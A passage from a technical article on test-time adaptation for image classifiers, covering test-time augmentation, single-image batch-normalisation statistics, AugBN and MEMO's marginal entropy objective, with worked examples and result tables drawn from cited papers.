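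Most of the gain also depended on altering the labelled examples. In a test with another model, altering only the test image raised accuracy from 60.0% to at most 60.3%, within the margin of error of about 0.7 points. Altering only the input did more for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. On 3,000 yes-or-no questions, taking a vote over its answers for the original picture and for variants from the diffusion model raised accuracy from 78.8% to 79.6% with two variants and to 81.1% with four.

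Altered copies made without an image generator can also help, at least for ordinary classifiers on small natural images. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, test-time augmentation lowered the error of a ResNet-26, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from 9.2% to 7.3% on CIFAR-10, from 18.4% to 14.8% on CIFAR-10.1, and from 22.5% to 19.9% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, however, it made all the models they tested slightly worse.

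Averaging can also help identify which predictions are wrong. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) compares a model's ordinary confidence with its confidence averaged over mirror images and two-pixel shifts. The score for each is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. On 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging raised the score from 0.920 to 0.939. On 13 other models, which had only a new final layer fitted to CIFAR-10, both measures scored 0.865. Counting how often the predictions agreed on a label scored only 0.742 in that group.

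### When averaging hurts

Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues (2020), in *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation*, found that averaging can turn many correct predictions into wrong ones even when it raises overall accuracy. The CIFAR-10 improvement above, for instance, is 190 fewer errors among 10,000 images. Averaging could have corrected 190 predictions and changed no others, or corrected 400 and made 210 correct ones wrong. The difference matters to anyone who has already checked that the model handles certain cases correctly.

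Sometimes the overall score falls too. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) tested the method on three sets of medical images, each 28 by 28 pixels: colorectal tissue, skin lesions and blood cells. He trained four kinds of model on each set, ranging from logistic regression, which fits one weight per pixel value and class, to ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters. The views combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, mild crops, changes in brightness and contrast, and some blur. The table gives accuracy without test-time augmentation and with 50 views.

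| Model | Tissue | Skin | Blood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Two-layer network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, although one of the drops is too small to show in the table. The only gain, for ResNet-18 on skin lesions, corresponds to about 32 of 2,005 test images.

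In Medeiros's results for the convolutional networks, accuracy fell most when a single altered view replaced the original image, by up to 43 points for ResNet-18 on tissue. Adding views then recovered part of the loss, although Medeiros writes that the damage grows with the number of views. In terms of the split above, averaging reduced error relative to a typical view, but this gain was smaller than the loss from the model's lower accuracy on altered images. More views can't fix this, because they only bring the result closer to the model's average prediction on altered images.

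His main explanation is a mismatch in normalisation statistics. Both convolutional networks use batch normalisation, with means and variances stored during training on unaltered images. Flips, crops and blur change the activations, so the stored values no longer match them, and the error passes from layer to layer. Because the views share this mismatch, averaging their predictions doesn't cancel it.

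The evidence for this explanation is mixed. On blood cells, ResNet-18 lost 7.2 points of accuracy at ten views when the original image was among the views and the batch normalisation statistics were unchanged, but only 1.3 points when the statistics were re-estimated from altered test images. On tissue, re-estimation made accuracy worse. Logistic regression and the two-layer network have no batch normalisation, yet they lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. The two networks that have it are also the only convolutional ones, so comparing the models can't separate the effect of normalisation from that of architecture.

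Medeiros also suggests that low resolution is a cause, since a small rotation changes a large share of the pixels in a 28 by 28 image. This can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10's images are only slightly larger and test-time augmentation helped there. A simpler possible explanation is that his models had never trained on altered images, whereas AlexNet had trained on the same kinds of patches that it later received as views. Medeiros didn't test models trained with augmentation or adapted from large pretrained networks. Both are common in practice, so his figures probably overstate the danger for many users.

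Keeping the original image among the views limits the damage when there are few views. With one altered view, it reduced the small network's loss on tissue from 37.0 to 8.6 points. With ten altered views, the original has a weight of only 1/11 in a plain average, so including it helps less. Bai and colleagues avoided this by giving the original image half the total weight regardless of the number of copies.

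### Choosing the alterations

Choosing a set of alterations means assuming that they leave the label unchanged. Mirroring an image doesn't change the label of a cat photo, but it makes the letter "b" look like a "d". Changing the colours is harmless for telling cars from trucks, but it could cause errors in a model that grades the ripeness of fruit.

The assumption can also fail on ordinary photos. Shanmugam and colleagues describe crops of a bougainvillea that cut out its white stamen, a detail that helps identify the flower. Averaging over such crops includes predictions from views that lack the evidence for the right answer. They also found that changing the scale led to confusion between turtles and terrapins. Mirror images would be safe in both cases, so the problem depends on both the alteration and the class, and an alteration that suits most of a dataset can still harm a few of its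 classes.

Even when the true label stays the same, the model may not treat the altered image the same way. Kalita and Singh applied six mild alterations to images from several datasets and recorded how often each one changed the prediction. These are the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over four networks pretrained on ImageNet and given a new final layer:

| Alteration | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
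| JPEG compression at quality 75 | 21.7% |
| Rotation by 2 degrees | 9.8% |
| Slight blur | 9.1% |
| Faint random noise | 6.1% |
| 10% more brightness | 2.8% |
| 10% more contrast | 2.5% |

The researchers checked whether the alterations preserved the labels by showing 360 altered images from three natural-image datasets to a vision-language model, which assigned all of them to their original class. A check by another model is weaker than one by people, but it suggests that most of the changed predictions reflect the classifiers' sensitivity to the alterations.

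The size of the change in pixels is a poor guide to this sensitivity. On CIFAR-10, the brightness change moved the images about twice as far in pixel terms as JPEG compression did, yet it changed far fewer predictions. The dataset matters too, and on larger photos of landscapes and buildings the same JPEG setting changed only 3.2% of predictions. A user therefore can't rely on an alteration looking mild, and should try it on labelled images similar to those the model will receive. (Random noise has a special use as an alteration, because averaging over many noisy copies can support mathematical guarantees.)

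### Learning how much each view should count

A plain average gives every view the same influence, even if one alteration is much less reliable than the others. Shanmugam and colleagues instead learn the weights from a labelled validation set. In the simplest version, each alteration $a_i$ has one weight $w_i$, and the prediction becomes

$$\hat{p}(y|x) = \sum_{i=1}^{B} w_i\, p_\theta(y|a_i(x))$$

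The model stays fixed. The user runs it on all the views of the validation images, then adjusts each alteration's weight until the combined predictions fit the known labels as well as possible. A more flexible version gives each alteration a separate weight for each class, so that tight crops could count for less in the score for "bougainvillea" than in the score for "sunflower". Because this version has many more weights to fit, it needs more labelled images.

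In the cat and dog example, suppose the third view comes from an alteration that often caused the model to misclassify validation images. With weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the averages become 0.52 for "cat" and 0.48 for "dog", and the answer changes to "cat". Each alteration has the same weight for every photo, so the third view would also have less influence on a photo where it was right.

The method is still a single-input method when its weights are learned, because the user chooses them with labelled data and fixes them beforehand. MEMO's learning rate is set the same way, though there are more weights to set. The method would no longer be single-input if it kept updating the weights as test inputs arrived.

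The choice of labelled data affects how to interpret a comparison between learned weights and plain test-time augmentation. Weights learned on clean photos reflect how reliable each alteration is on clean photos, and may be wrong for foggy ones. Weights learned on labelled foggy photos could do better in fog, but learning them requires information about the shift that plain test-time augmentation doesn't use.

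### Cost

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Ordinary classification takes one, and test-time augmentation with $B$ views takes $B$, so AlexNet's ten patches required ten passes for each image. The method needs no gradients, and the passes don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can run them in parallel if it has enough memory.

Creating the views also takes time. Zhang and colleagues measured about 0.77 seconds per image for ResNet-50 with 64 views and 0.06 seconds with four. With 64 views, most of the time went into making the altered copies, which their program did one after another. Kalita and Singh's consistency check requires seven passes, but it took between 8 and 15 times as long as a single pass, depending on the network. Generated views can take much longer. Bai and colleagues' diffusion model needed 0.92 seconds for one image at a noise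 level close to the one in their main experiments, or 0.23 seconds with a faster sampling procedure.

The benefit of extra views shrinks quickly. The random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of independent draws, so going from four views to 64 takes 16 times as many passes but reduces this variation only by a factor of four. In Bai and colleagues' tests, the first generated copy added 3.8 percentage points of accuracy, the second 2.0 and the third 0.2.

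## Re-estimating normalisation statistics from one input

Unlike test-time augmentation, single-point batch-normalisation adaptation changes the network's internal calculations by correcting its normalisation statistics. It needs only one run of the network, which Zhang and colleagues measured at about 0.025 seconds per image on ResNet-50, roughly a thirtieth of the time that test-time augmentation took with 64 views.

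### What a batch-normalisation layer computes

A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of channels. Each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly one learned pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each position in the image. For each channel, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts the mean $\mu$, divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, then applies the learned scale and shift that Tent adjusts.

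During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, averaged over all its images and all positions in the grid. The layer also keeps a running average of each. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Test-time Batch Normalization*, write the update for the mean as

$$\mu_{\text{run}} \leftarrow \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\mu_{\text{run}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much the newest batch counts. Once training ends, the layer uses the running averages for every input. A prediction then no longer depends on which other images are in the batch, but the rescaling is only right for images whose activations resemble those from training.

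Corruptions break this condition. Fog lowers contrast, for example, so the activations in an edge channel become smaller and vary less. Suppose the stored mean is 10 and the stored standard deviation is 4, but in fog the true values are 6 and 2. Rescaling with the stored values gives activations with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. As with Medeiros's altered images, the error passes from layer to layer. Rescaling with 6 and 2 would bring the mean back to 0 and the standard deviation back to 1.

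This repair is complete only if the corruption just shifts and stretches each channel. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that this is a fair approximation for ImageNet-C. ResNet-50 made more errors the further a corruption moved its means and variances from their stored values, and the relationship was nearly linear within a family such as noise or blur. Using statistics from the corrupted images reduced the error on all 15 corruptions. The researchers conclude that the corrupted images still contain the patterns the network relies on, because rescaling could not have restored patterns that the corruption had destroyed.

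### How one image can supply an estimate

The mean and variance of a channel are averages over positions as well as images, so one image already provides many values. For a grid of height $H$ and width $W$, the estimates are

$$\mu_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,k} z_{jk}, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{j,k}(z_{jk}-\mu_{\text{test}})^2$$

In ResNet-50's first batch-normalisation layer, a single image gives a 112 by 112 grid, or 12,544 values per channel. Noise and fog usually affect the whole image, so these values contain a good deal of information about the corruption.

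Statistics estimated from one image also depend on what the picture shows. A channel that responds to stripes has a high mean on a photo of a zebra, and subtracting that mean removes some of the evidence for "zebra". The problem is worse in the last layers, where the grid is only 7 by 7 and the channels respond to larger parts of objects. Schneider and colleagues found some of the largest shifts in these layers, so the single-image estimate is least reliable in a part of the network that needs correcting.

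### Mixing the stored and new statistics

Schneider and colleagues therefore move the stored values only part of the way towards the new ones. With one test image, the rule is

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+1}\,\mu_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{N+1}\,\mu_{\text{test}}, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \frac{N}{N+1}\,\sigma^2_{\text{train}} + \frac{1}{N+1}\,\sigma^2_{\text{test}}$$

With $N=16$, a stored mean of 0 and a test mean of 3.4 give a mixed mean of $\bar\mu = 3.4/17 = 0.2$. A stored variance of 1 and a test variance of 4.4 give a mixed variance of 1.2. Before the learned scale and shift, an activation of 3.4 then becomes about 2.9, compared with 3.4 under the stored statistics.

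The number $N$ sets the weight of the stored training statistics, as if they came from $N$ images and the test image were one more. The real training set has over a million images, but $N$ should be far smaller if the test photo is unlike them, for example because it is foggy. An infinite $N$ gives ordinary classification, and $N=0$ discards the stored statistics.

Schneider and colleagues measured the effect of $N$ when a ResNet-50 adapts to one ImageNet-C image at a time:

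| $N$ | Weight of the test image | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 117.8 |
| 2 | 33% | 98.8 |
| 4 | 20% | 81.1 |
| 8 | 11% | 72.8 |
| 16 | 5.9% | 71.4 |
| 32 | 3.0% | 72.7 |
| 64 | 1.5% | 74.3 |
| 128 | 0.8% | 75.4 |
| No adaptation | 0% | 76.7 |

Setting $N$ too small does much more harm than setting it too large. As $N$ grows too large, the benefit fades and the model behaves as it did before adaptation. If $N$ is too small, the statistics describe the content of one picture and the model does much worse than without adaptation, making more errors than AlexNet at $N=1$.

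A simple calculation for the mean explains this pattern. Let $d$ be the difference between the stored mean and the true mean under the corruption, and let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of single-image means around that true mean. The expected squared error of the mixed mean is

$$\left(\frac{N}{N+1}\right)^2 d^2 + \left(\frac{1}{N+1}\right)^2\tau^2$$

The first term comes from trusting outdated statistics and the second from trusting one picture. The sum is smallest at $N=\tau^2/d^2$. If single-image means vary four times as much as the corruption shifts the true mean, the best $N$ is 16. With $d=1$ and $\tau=4$, the squared error is 1 without adaptation, 0.94 at $N=16$ and 16 at $N=0$. (Schneider and colleagues analyse a fuller version that includes the variance.)

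The effect on accuracy is larger than the small calculated improvement, from 1 to 0.94, suggests, possibly because ResNet-50 has 53 batch-normalisation layers and each one passes partly corrected activations to the next. The formula also implies that the best $N$ varies between channels and between corruptions, because $d$ and $\tau$ do. For a clean image, $d$ is close to zero and it is best to keep the stored values.

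### Results with one image and with more

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues mainly wanted to show what models could gain from many images with the same corruption. They divided the images for each corruption and severity into groups of $n$ and computed new statistics for each group. The weights in the rule become $N/(N+n)$ and $n/(N+n)$. For each group size, the table gives ResNet-50's lowest mCE across the values of $N$ they tried.

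| Images in the group | Best $N$ | Weight of the new statistics | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 6% | 71.4 |
| 2 | 16 | 11% | 69.6 |
| 4 | 16 | 20% | 67.5 |
| 8 | 32 | 20% | 65.0 |
| 16 | 32 | 33% | 63.3 |
| 32 | 64 | 33% | 62.2 |
| 64 | 128 | 33% | 61.7 |

Adapting with one image gives a 5.3-point improvement, about a third of the improvement from 64 images. If the stored statistics get no weight, adaptation needs about eight images to match the unadapted model. A running average over test images reportedly does nearly as well as adapting to the full test set, even when the images arrive one at a time. It isn't a single-input method, though, because it carries information from one input to the next.

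The gain from one image was smaller for networks trained for robustness. Four such ResNet-50s, including one trained with AugMix, improved by about 2.5 to 4 points. With large groups of images, all 25 ImageNet models in a standard software library improved, often by around 10 points, so the benefit isn't limited to ResNet-50.

Zhang and colleagues later tested the single-image version with $N=16$ and got the same mCE of 71.4 for ResNet-50. The error on ImageNet-R also fell, from 63.9% to 61.1%. For a network trained with two kinds of heavy augmentation, the mCE fell from 53.6 to 51.3. MEMO uses the same adjusted statistics by default when a network has batch normalisation.

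### Shifts that new statistics do not correct

New statistics help little when the network relies on the wrong patterns. In Schneider and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-A, error stayed above 99% even when the statistics came from groups of images. Zhang and colleagues' single-image version lowered ResNet-50's error there from 100.0% to 99.4%, which means it classified about 45 more of the 7,500 photographs correctly. Results were only slightly better on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds. Adapting with groups of images lowered the error from 78.2% to 76.0%, while a similar network with a different kind of normalisation had an error of 70.8% without adapting.

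Adapting on groups of images also barely helped when Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions together. The error was 60.9%, compared with 61.1% without adaptation. A group that mixes fog, noise and blur has average statistics that suit none of them. In *SITA*, Khurana, Paul and colleagues (2021) report that the accuracy of online adaptation with large batches on CIFAR-10-C dropped from 81.2% to 67.6% when images with all 15 corruptions arrived in one stream. Single-image adaptation avoids this problem because it computes the statistics for a foggy image from that image alone.

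Pretraining on a very large image collection can remove the benefit of re-estimating the statistics. Schneider and colleagues tested ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, on groups of images from ImageNet-C. When the network had trained on ImageNet alone, re-estimation lowered its mCE from 66.6 to 56.7. When it had first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the mCE barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a bigger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Their explanation is that such varied training leaves little difference between the statistics of clean and corrupted images.

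Zhang and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics from single images raised the ImageNet-A error of an Instagram-pretrained ResNeXt-101 from 54.9% to 58.9%, but lowered the error of the version trained only on ImageNet from 90.0% to 88.8%. The formula above predicts this increase for a small $d$, since there is almost nothing to correct and the test image contributes mainly noise. Pretraining on web-scale data has become common, so the 2020 gains are probably a poor guide to newer models.

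### Drawing the statistics from altered copies

Khurana and colleagues try to make the single-image estimate less noisy. Their method, AugBN, sends the image and a few altered copies through the network together and computes each channel's statistics over all of them. The original has half the total weight and the $m$ copies share the rest, so the new mean is

$$\mu_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\mu(x) + \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu(\hat x_i)$$

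where $\mu(x)$ is the channel's mean on the original and $\mu(\hat x_i)$ its mean on copy $i$. AugBN then mixes the result with the stored statistics. The copies affect only the statistics, and the prediction comes from the original image. For classification, the researchers used two copies, each with a random sequence of rotations, flips and colour changes.

Another proposed method chooses the weight of the stored statistics separately for each image. The network classifies the image with eight different weights, keeps the three predictions with the lowest entropy, and takes a majority vote among them. A graphics processor can do this in one batch, but with two copies it takes about 24 times as much computation as ordinary classification.

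The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C and a ResNet-50 on the other two sets. The corrupted images are all at the highest severity, which is why the scores are low.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.4% | 20.5% | 35.4% |
| Averaging predictions over the same copies | 61.3% | 20.5% | 35.2% |
| One image's statistics, stored values discarded | 55.8% | 0.3% | 1.4% |
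| Schneider and colleagues' rule, $N=16$ | 65.1% | 24.5% | 38.4% |
| AugBN, one weight for all images | 71.8% | 25.0% | 39.5% |
| AugBN, weight chosen for each image | 73.1% | 25.5% | 40.3% |

On ImageNet-C, most of the gain comes from the original rule, and the altered copies add only half a point. The copies appear to matter more on CIFAR-10-C, perhaps because its small images give fewer positions to average over. However, AugBN also gave the stored statistics a weight of 0.7 on CIFAR-10-C (equivalent to $N\approx2.3$), while the rule it was compared with gave them 0.94. Some of the 6.7-point difference could come from AugBN's better-suited weight.

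Choosing the weight for each image is useful when clean and corrupted images arrive together. Khurana and colleagues show that the best fixed weight differs between clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and a user with a single photo may not know which kind it is. *Medical Image Segmentation with InTEnt* (2024) avoids the choice by combining predictions from a range of weights. Other methods vary the correction within the network. Xiao and Snoek describe one that corrects the stored statistics only when the image's own statistics differ significantly from them, and another, DCN, that learns a separate mixing weight for each channel. DCN needs meta-learning beforehand, so it isn't a single-input method.

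Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues (2021) introduced MixNorm for test batches of any size. It also starts from one image's statistics, but according to *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), it refines them with a moving average over earlier test images. It therefore doesn't meet the requirement that nothing carries over from one image to the next.

### Networks without stored statistics

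Many networks have no batch normalisation. Group normalisation computes its mean and variance over groups of channels within one image. Layer normalisation, the usual choice in transformers, computes them over all the channels of one token, which for an image model is a small square patch. Both work the same way in training and in use, so there are no stored statistics to replace.

Networks with group or layer normalisation are less sensitive to the number of test images. In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), Tent's performance on a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation degraded severely when batches had fewer than eight images, while networks with group or layer normalisation remained fairly stable. These networks also perform better on corrupted images before adaptation. Schneider and colleagues' ResNet-50 with group normalisation had an mCE of 72.4 without adaptation, close to the 71.4 that the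 batch-normalised version reached by adapting to one image.

But computing statistics from the current input doesn't remove the shift. Cha, Kwon and Lee (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration*, point out that layer normalisation averages over the channels of one token, whereas a corruption shifts a channel across all the tokens. Suppose fog raises one channel by 2 in every token and lowers another by 2. Each token's average stays the same, so subtracting it leaves both shifts in place.

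Recent methods for transformers correct these shifts using statistics recorded beforehand on clean images. QuAR, from Cha and colleagues, rescales each channel in the last few blocks towards its recorded mean and standard deviation. It is designed for models that use low-precision numbers to save memory, but it also raised a full-precision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C by 3.8 points from 55.6%. Adaptive Quantile Recalibration, from *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration* (Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues, 2025), matches 101 percentiles of each channel instead of the mean and standard deviation. It raised a transformer's accuracy on ImageNet-C at medium severity from 60.0% to 63.8%.

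Both results come from methods that use more than one image. QuAR keeps running averages over earlier images, and Mehrbod and colleagues used batches of 128. A standard vision transformer divides an image into 196 patches, so one image gives 196 values per channel, which is very few for estimating 101 percentiles.

Some transformers contain batch normalisation, and the original technique works on them, though the gains are small. Zhang and colleagues tested it on RVT*-small, a transformer built for robustness. The mCE fell from 49.4 to 48.0 and the error on ImageNet-R fell from 52.3% to 51.1%, but the error on ImageNet-A rose from 73.9% to 74.4%.

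For transformers, a closer single-input counterpart is to change the learned scale and shift instead of the mean and variance. *When Can Test-Time Adaptation Help Zero-Shot CT Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies this to models that detect abnormalities in three-dimensional CT scans. Its method, CARVE, creates slightly altered copies of each scan, keeps those with the most confident predictions, and takes a few gradient steps on the scales and shifts in selected transformer blocks. It then classifies the original scan and restores the old values before the next one. CARVE needs no stored statistics, but it requires gradients and extra passes.

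## Adapting all the weights to one input

Unlike CARVE, MEMO (marginal entropy minimization with one test point) adjusts every weight in the network for each image. It makes the same kind of altered copies of the image as test-time augmentation, but uses them to compute a gradient step instead of the answer.

### The procedure line by line

For each input, MEMO goes through six steps:

1. Draw $B$ alterations at random and apply each one to the input, which gives $B$ views.
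2. Run the model on the views and average the probabilities to get the marginal prediction.
3. Compute the entropy of the marginal prediction.
4. Take one gradient step on all the weights to lower that entropy.
5. Classify the original, unaltered input with the new weights.
6. Restore the old weights.

Zhang and colleagues make the views with AugMix. Teja S and Fleuret (2021), in *Test time Adaptation through Perturbation Robustness*, give its recipe. The program builds several short chains $c_i$, each made of one to three random edits such as a rotation, a shear or a reduction in the number of colours. It blends the results using random weights $w_i$ that add up to one, then blends the mixture with the original image:

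$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_i w_i\, c_i(x)$$

Here $m$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Blending is meant to keep the views realistic, because long sequences of edits can produce images unlike any in the training data. AugMix leaves out edits that resemble the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, so the edits don't expose the model to the benchmarks' noise or blur.

With $\bar p_\theta(\cdot|x)$ for the marginal prediction, the gradient step and the final answer are

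$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\nabla_\theta H\big(\bar p_\theta(\cdot|x)\big), \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_y\, p_{\theta'}(y|x)$$

Zhang and colleagues used 64 views and a learning rate of 0.00025 for ResNet-50, and 32 views and a learning rate of 0.005 for the smaller ResNet-26. They used a single step because it was enough to improve accuracy and kept computation low.

For the transformer RVT*-small, they replaced the plain gradient step with AdamW, an update rule that scales each weight's change using running averages of past gradients. These averages must be reset along with the weights if nothing is to carry over between inputs. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) point out that the first step of an Adam-type rule after such a reset depends almost entirely on the sign of each weight's gradient. An image on which the model is nearly certain can therefore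 move the weights as far as one on which it is undecided.

### One step in numbers

The cat and dog photo from the discussion of test-time augmentation had three views, to which the model gave "cat" probabilities of 0.60, 0.55 and 0.05. Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.52 on the original photo. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the model has only one adjustable weight, $b$, which starts at zero. The model adds $b$ to its score for "cat" on every image. (These scores, or logits, are the numbers a network computes just before it converts them into probabilities.)

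With $p_i$ for the probability of "cat" on view $i$ and $\bar p$ for the average, the gradient is a special case of a formula that Sukumar and Thayasiyam derive:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial b} = -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i(1-p_i)\,\log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

This comes to 0.072. With a learning rate of 2, $b$ becomes −0.145 and the probabilities of "cat" change as follows:

| | Before the step | After the step |
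|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.600 | 0.565 |
| View 2 | 0.550 | 0.514 |
| View 3 | 0.050 | 0.044 |
| Marginal prediction | 0.400 | 0.374 |
| Original photo | 0.520 | 0.484 |

The entropy of the marginal prediction falls only from 0.673 to 0.661, but the answer for the original photo changes from "cat" to "dog", so MEMO has introduced an error if the animal is a cat.

The logarithm in the formula sets the direction of the step, which favours whichever class leads in the marginal prediction, however small its lead. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ sets how much each view contributes, and is about 0.24 for the two undecided views and 0.05 for the confident one, view 3. View 3 therefore adds little to the size of the step, although "dog" leads only because of it.

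*USE* (2026), a paper on prompt tuning, describes this kind of objective as pseudo-labelling, which means training a model on labels that it produced itself. The entropy of the marginal prediction can be written as

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(-\sum_y p_i(y)\log\bar p(y)\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is small when view $i$ puts its probability on classes that already have high probability in the average prediction, so this average serves in place of the missing label.

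### Predicting on the unaltered image

In the example, the original photo's prediction had to move with the views' predictions because they shared one adjustable number. A real network has millions of weights, so a step computed on the views may affect the prediction on the original image differently. *Rethinking the Test-Time Prompt Tuning Objective from the Perspective of Calibration* (2026) found that, in prompt tuning on CLIP with standard entropy minimisation, the prediction from the views differed from the prediction on the original image for 20.9% of the images.

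Predicting from the original input helps when the alterations reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10-C images with the most severe loss of contrast, Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-26 had an error of 29.7%. Averaging predictions over the altered views raised the error to 32.9%, while MEMO lowered it to 28.3%. The protection is only partial, since on the most severe defocus blur MEMO also raised the error, from 24.1% to 26.4%, though averaging raised it further, to 28.3%.

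MEMO's answer comes from the original image, so it needs to be tested separately from the averaged prediction. Sukumar and Thayasiyam report that MEMO's adaptation step improved the averaged prediction in none of 54 configurations, but that result doesn't show whether the step improves MEMO's answer.

### Entropy of the average and average of the entropies

A user could instead compute the entropy of each view's prediction and lower the average of those values. Zhang and colleagues call this the conditional entropy:

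$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i)$$

Conditional entropy differs from the marginal entropy, $H(\bar p)$, when views disagree. Suppose one view gives the probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and another gives (0.1, 0.9). Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the conditional entropy is 0.325. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), so the marginal entropy is 0.693. A model that makes confident but conflicting predictions across views therefore scores well on conditional entropy and badly on marginal entropy.

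The table adds two cases in which the views agree. It also includes the pairwise cross-entropy, another alternative that Zhang and colleagues tested. This measure averages, over all pairs of views, how poorly one view's probabilities predict the other's.

| Predictions on the two views | Marginal entropy | Conditional entropy | Pairwise cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 2.083 |
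| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

Marginal entropy is the same in the top two rows, so it can't distinguish confident disagreement from shared doubt. Sukumar and Thayasiyam use a standard identity that separates the two:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i) + \text{JS}(p_1,\ldots,p_B)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the views' predictions lie from their average and is zero when they all agree. In the top row, 0.693 is the sum of 0.325 from uncertainty within the individual predictions and 0.368 from disagreement between them. In the middle row, the entire total comes from uncertainty within the individual predictions.

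MEMO lowers the marginal entropy, which is the sum of the views' average entropy and their disagreement, so a single step doesn't have to lower both parts. Sukumar and Thayasiyam constructed a case with three views and four classes in which one step reduced the marginal entropy from 1.0714 to 1.0699 while the disagreement rose slightly, from 0.3709 to 0.3714, because the average entropy fell by more than the disagreement rose. Both parts must be small only when the marginal entropy is close to zero, and one step on a problem with 1,000 classes rarely brings it that low.

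In the top row, the two classes are exactly tied in the marginal prediction, so the logarithm in the gradient formula is zero. MEMO's step therefore changes nothing, even though the penalty for disagreement is largest at a tie. Exact ties hardly ever occur in practice, but near a tie, chance differences between the views can decide which class the step favours.

### Why reward confidence at all

Penalising disagreement is easy to justify because all the views should show the same object. Rewarding confidence requires the further assumption that class boundaries lie where data are sparse. For example, there are many photos of cats and many of trucks, but few images halfway between them. If a model is undecided about an ordinary photo, its boundary probably runs through a region full of images and should move away from that region.

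Grandvalet and Bengio (2004), in *Semi-Supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, used entropy in this way to learn from unlabelled examples alongside labelled ones. They called the assumption the "cluster assumption" and found that adjusting the weight of the unlabelled examples gave some protection when the assumption was false. MEMO has no labelled examples to constrain the model, so it relies on a small learning rate and a limit of one step.

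The assumption is also less helpful for one image than for a large collection, which can show where images are plentiful and where they are rare. For a single image, the assumption implies at most that the boundary shouldn't pass close to that image. It doesn't determine which side the image belongs on, so MEMO uses the class with the highest probability in the marginal prediction. When classes look alike, as turtles and terrapins do, many photos may really lie near the boundary, so there is less reason to require a confident prediction.

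### Separating agreement from confidence

Zhang and colleagues tested which part of the objective matters by replacing the objective and changing nothing else. The table shows the results for a ResNet-26 on the CIFAR sets and for RVT*-small on the ImageNet sets. Values are error rates in percent, except for ImageNet-C, where they are mCE. The researchers did not test pairwise cross-entropy on the ImageNet sets.

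| What the step lowers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no adaptation) | 9.2 | 18.4 | 22.5 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| Marginal entropy (MEMO) | 7.3 | 14.7 | 19.6 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Conditional entropy | 7.6 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 41.2 | 44.2 | 69.7 |
| Pairwise cross-entropy | 7.6 | 15.3 | 20.0 | – | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that agreement and confidence both contribute, but the differences between the objectives are small. Conditional entropy, which does not penalize disagreement, gains 8.2 points on ImageNet-C, compared with MEMO's 8.8, and does slightly better than MEMO on ImageNet-A. MEMO's 0.3-point advantage on CIFAR-10 amounts to 30 images. The alternatives also used the learning rate chosen for MEMO and might have done better with their own. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from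 making the model more confident on altered copies, with a small extra benefit from penalizing disagreement.

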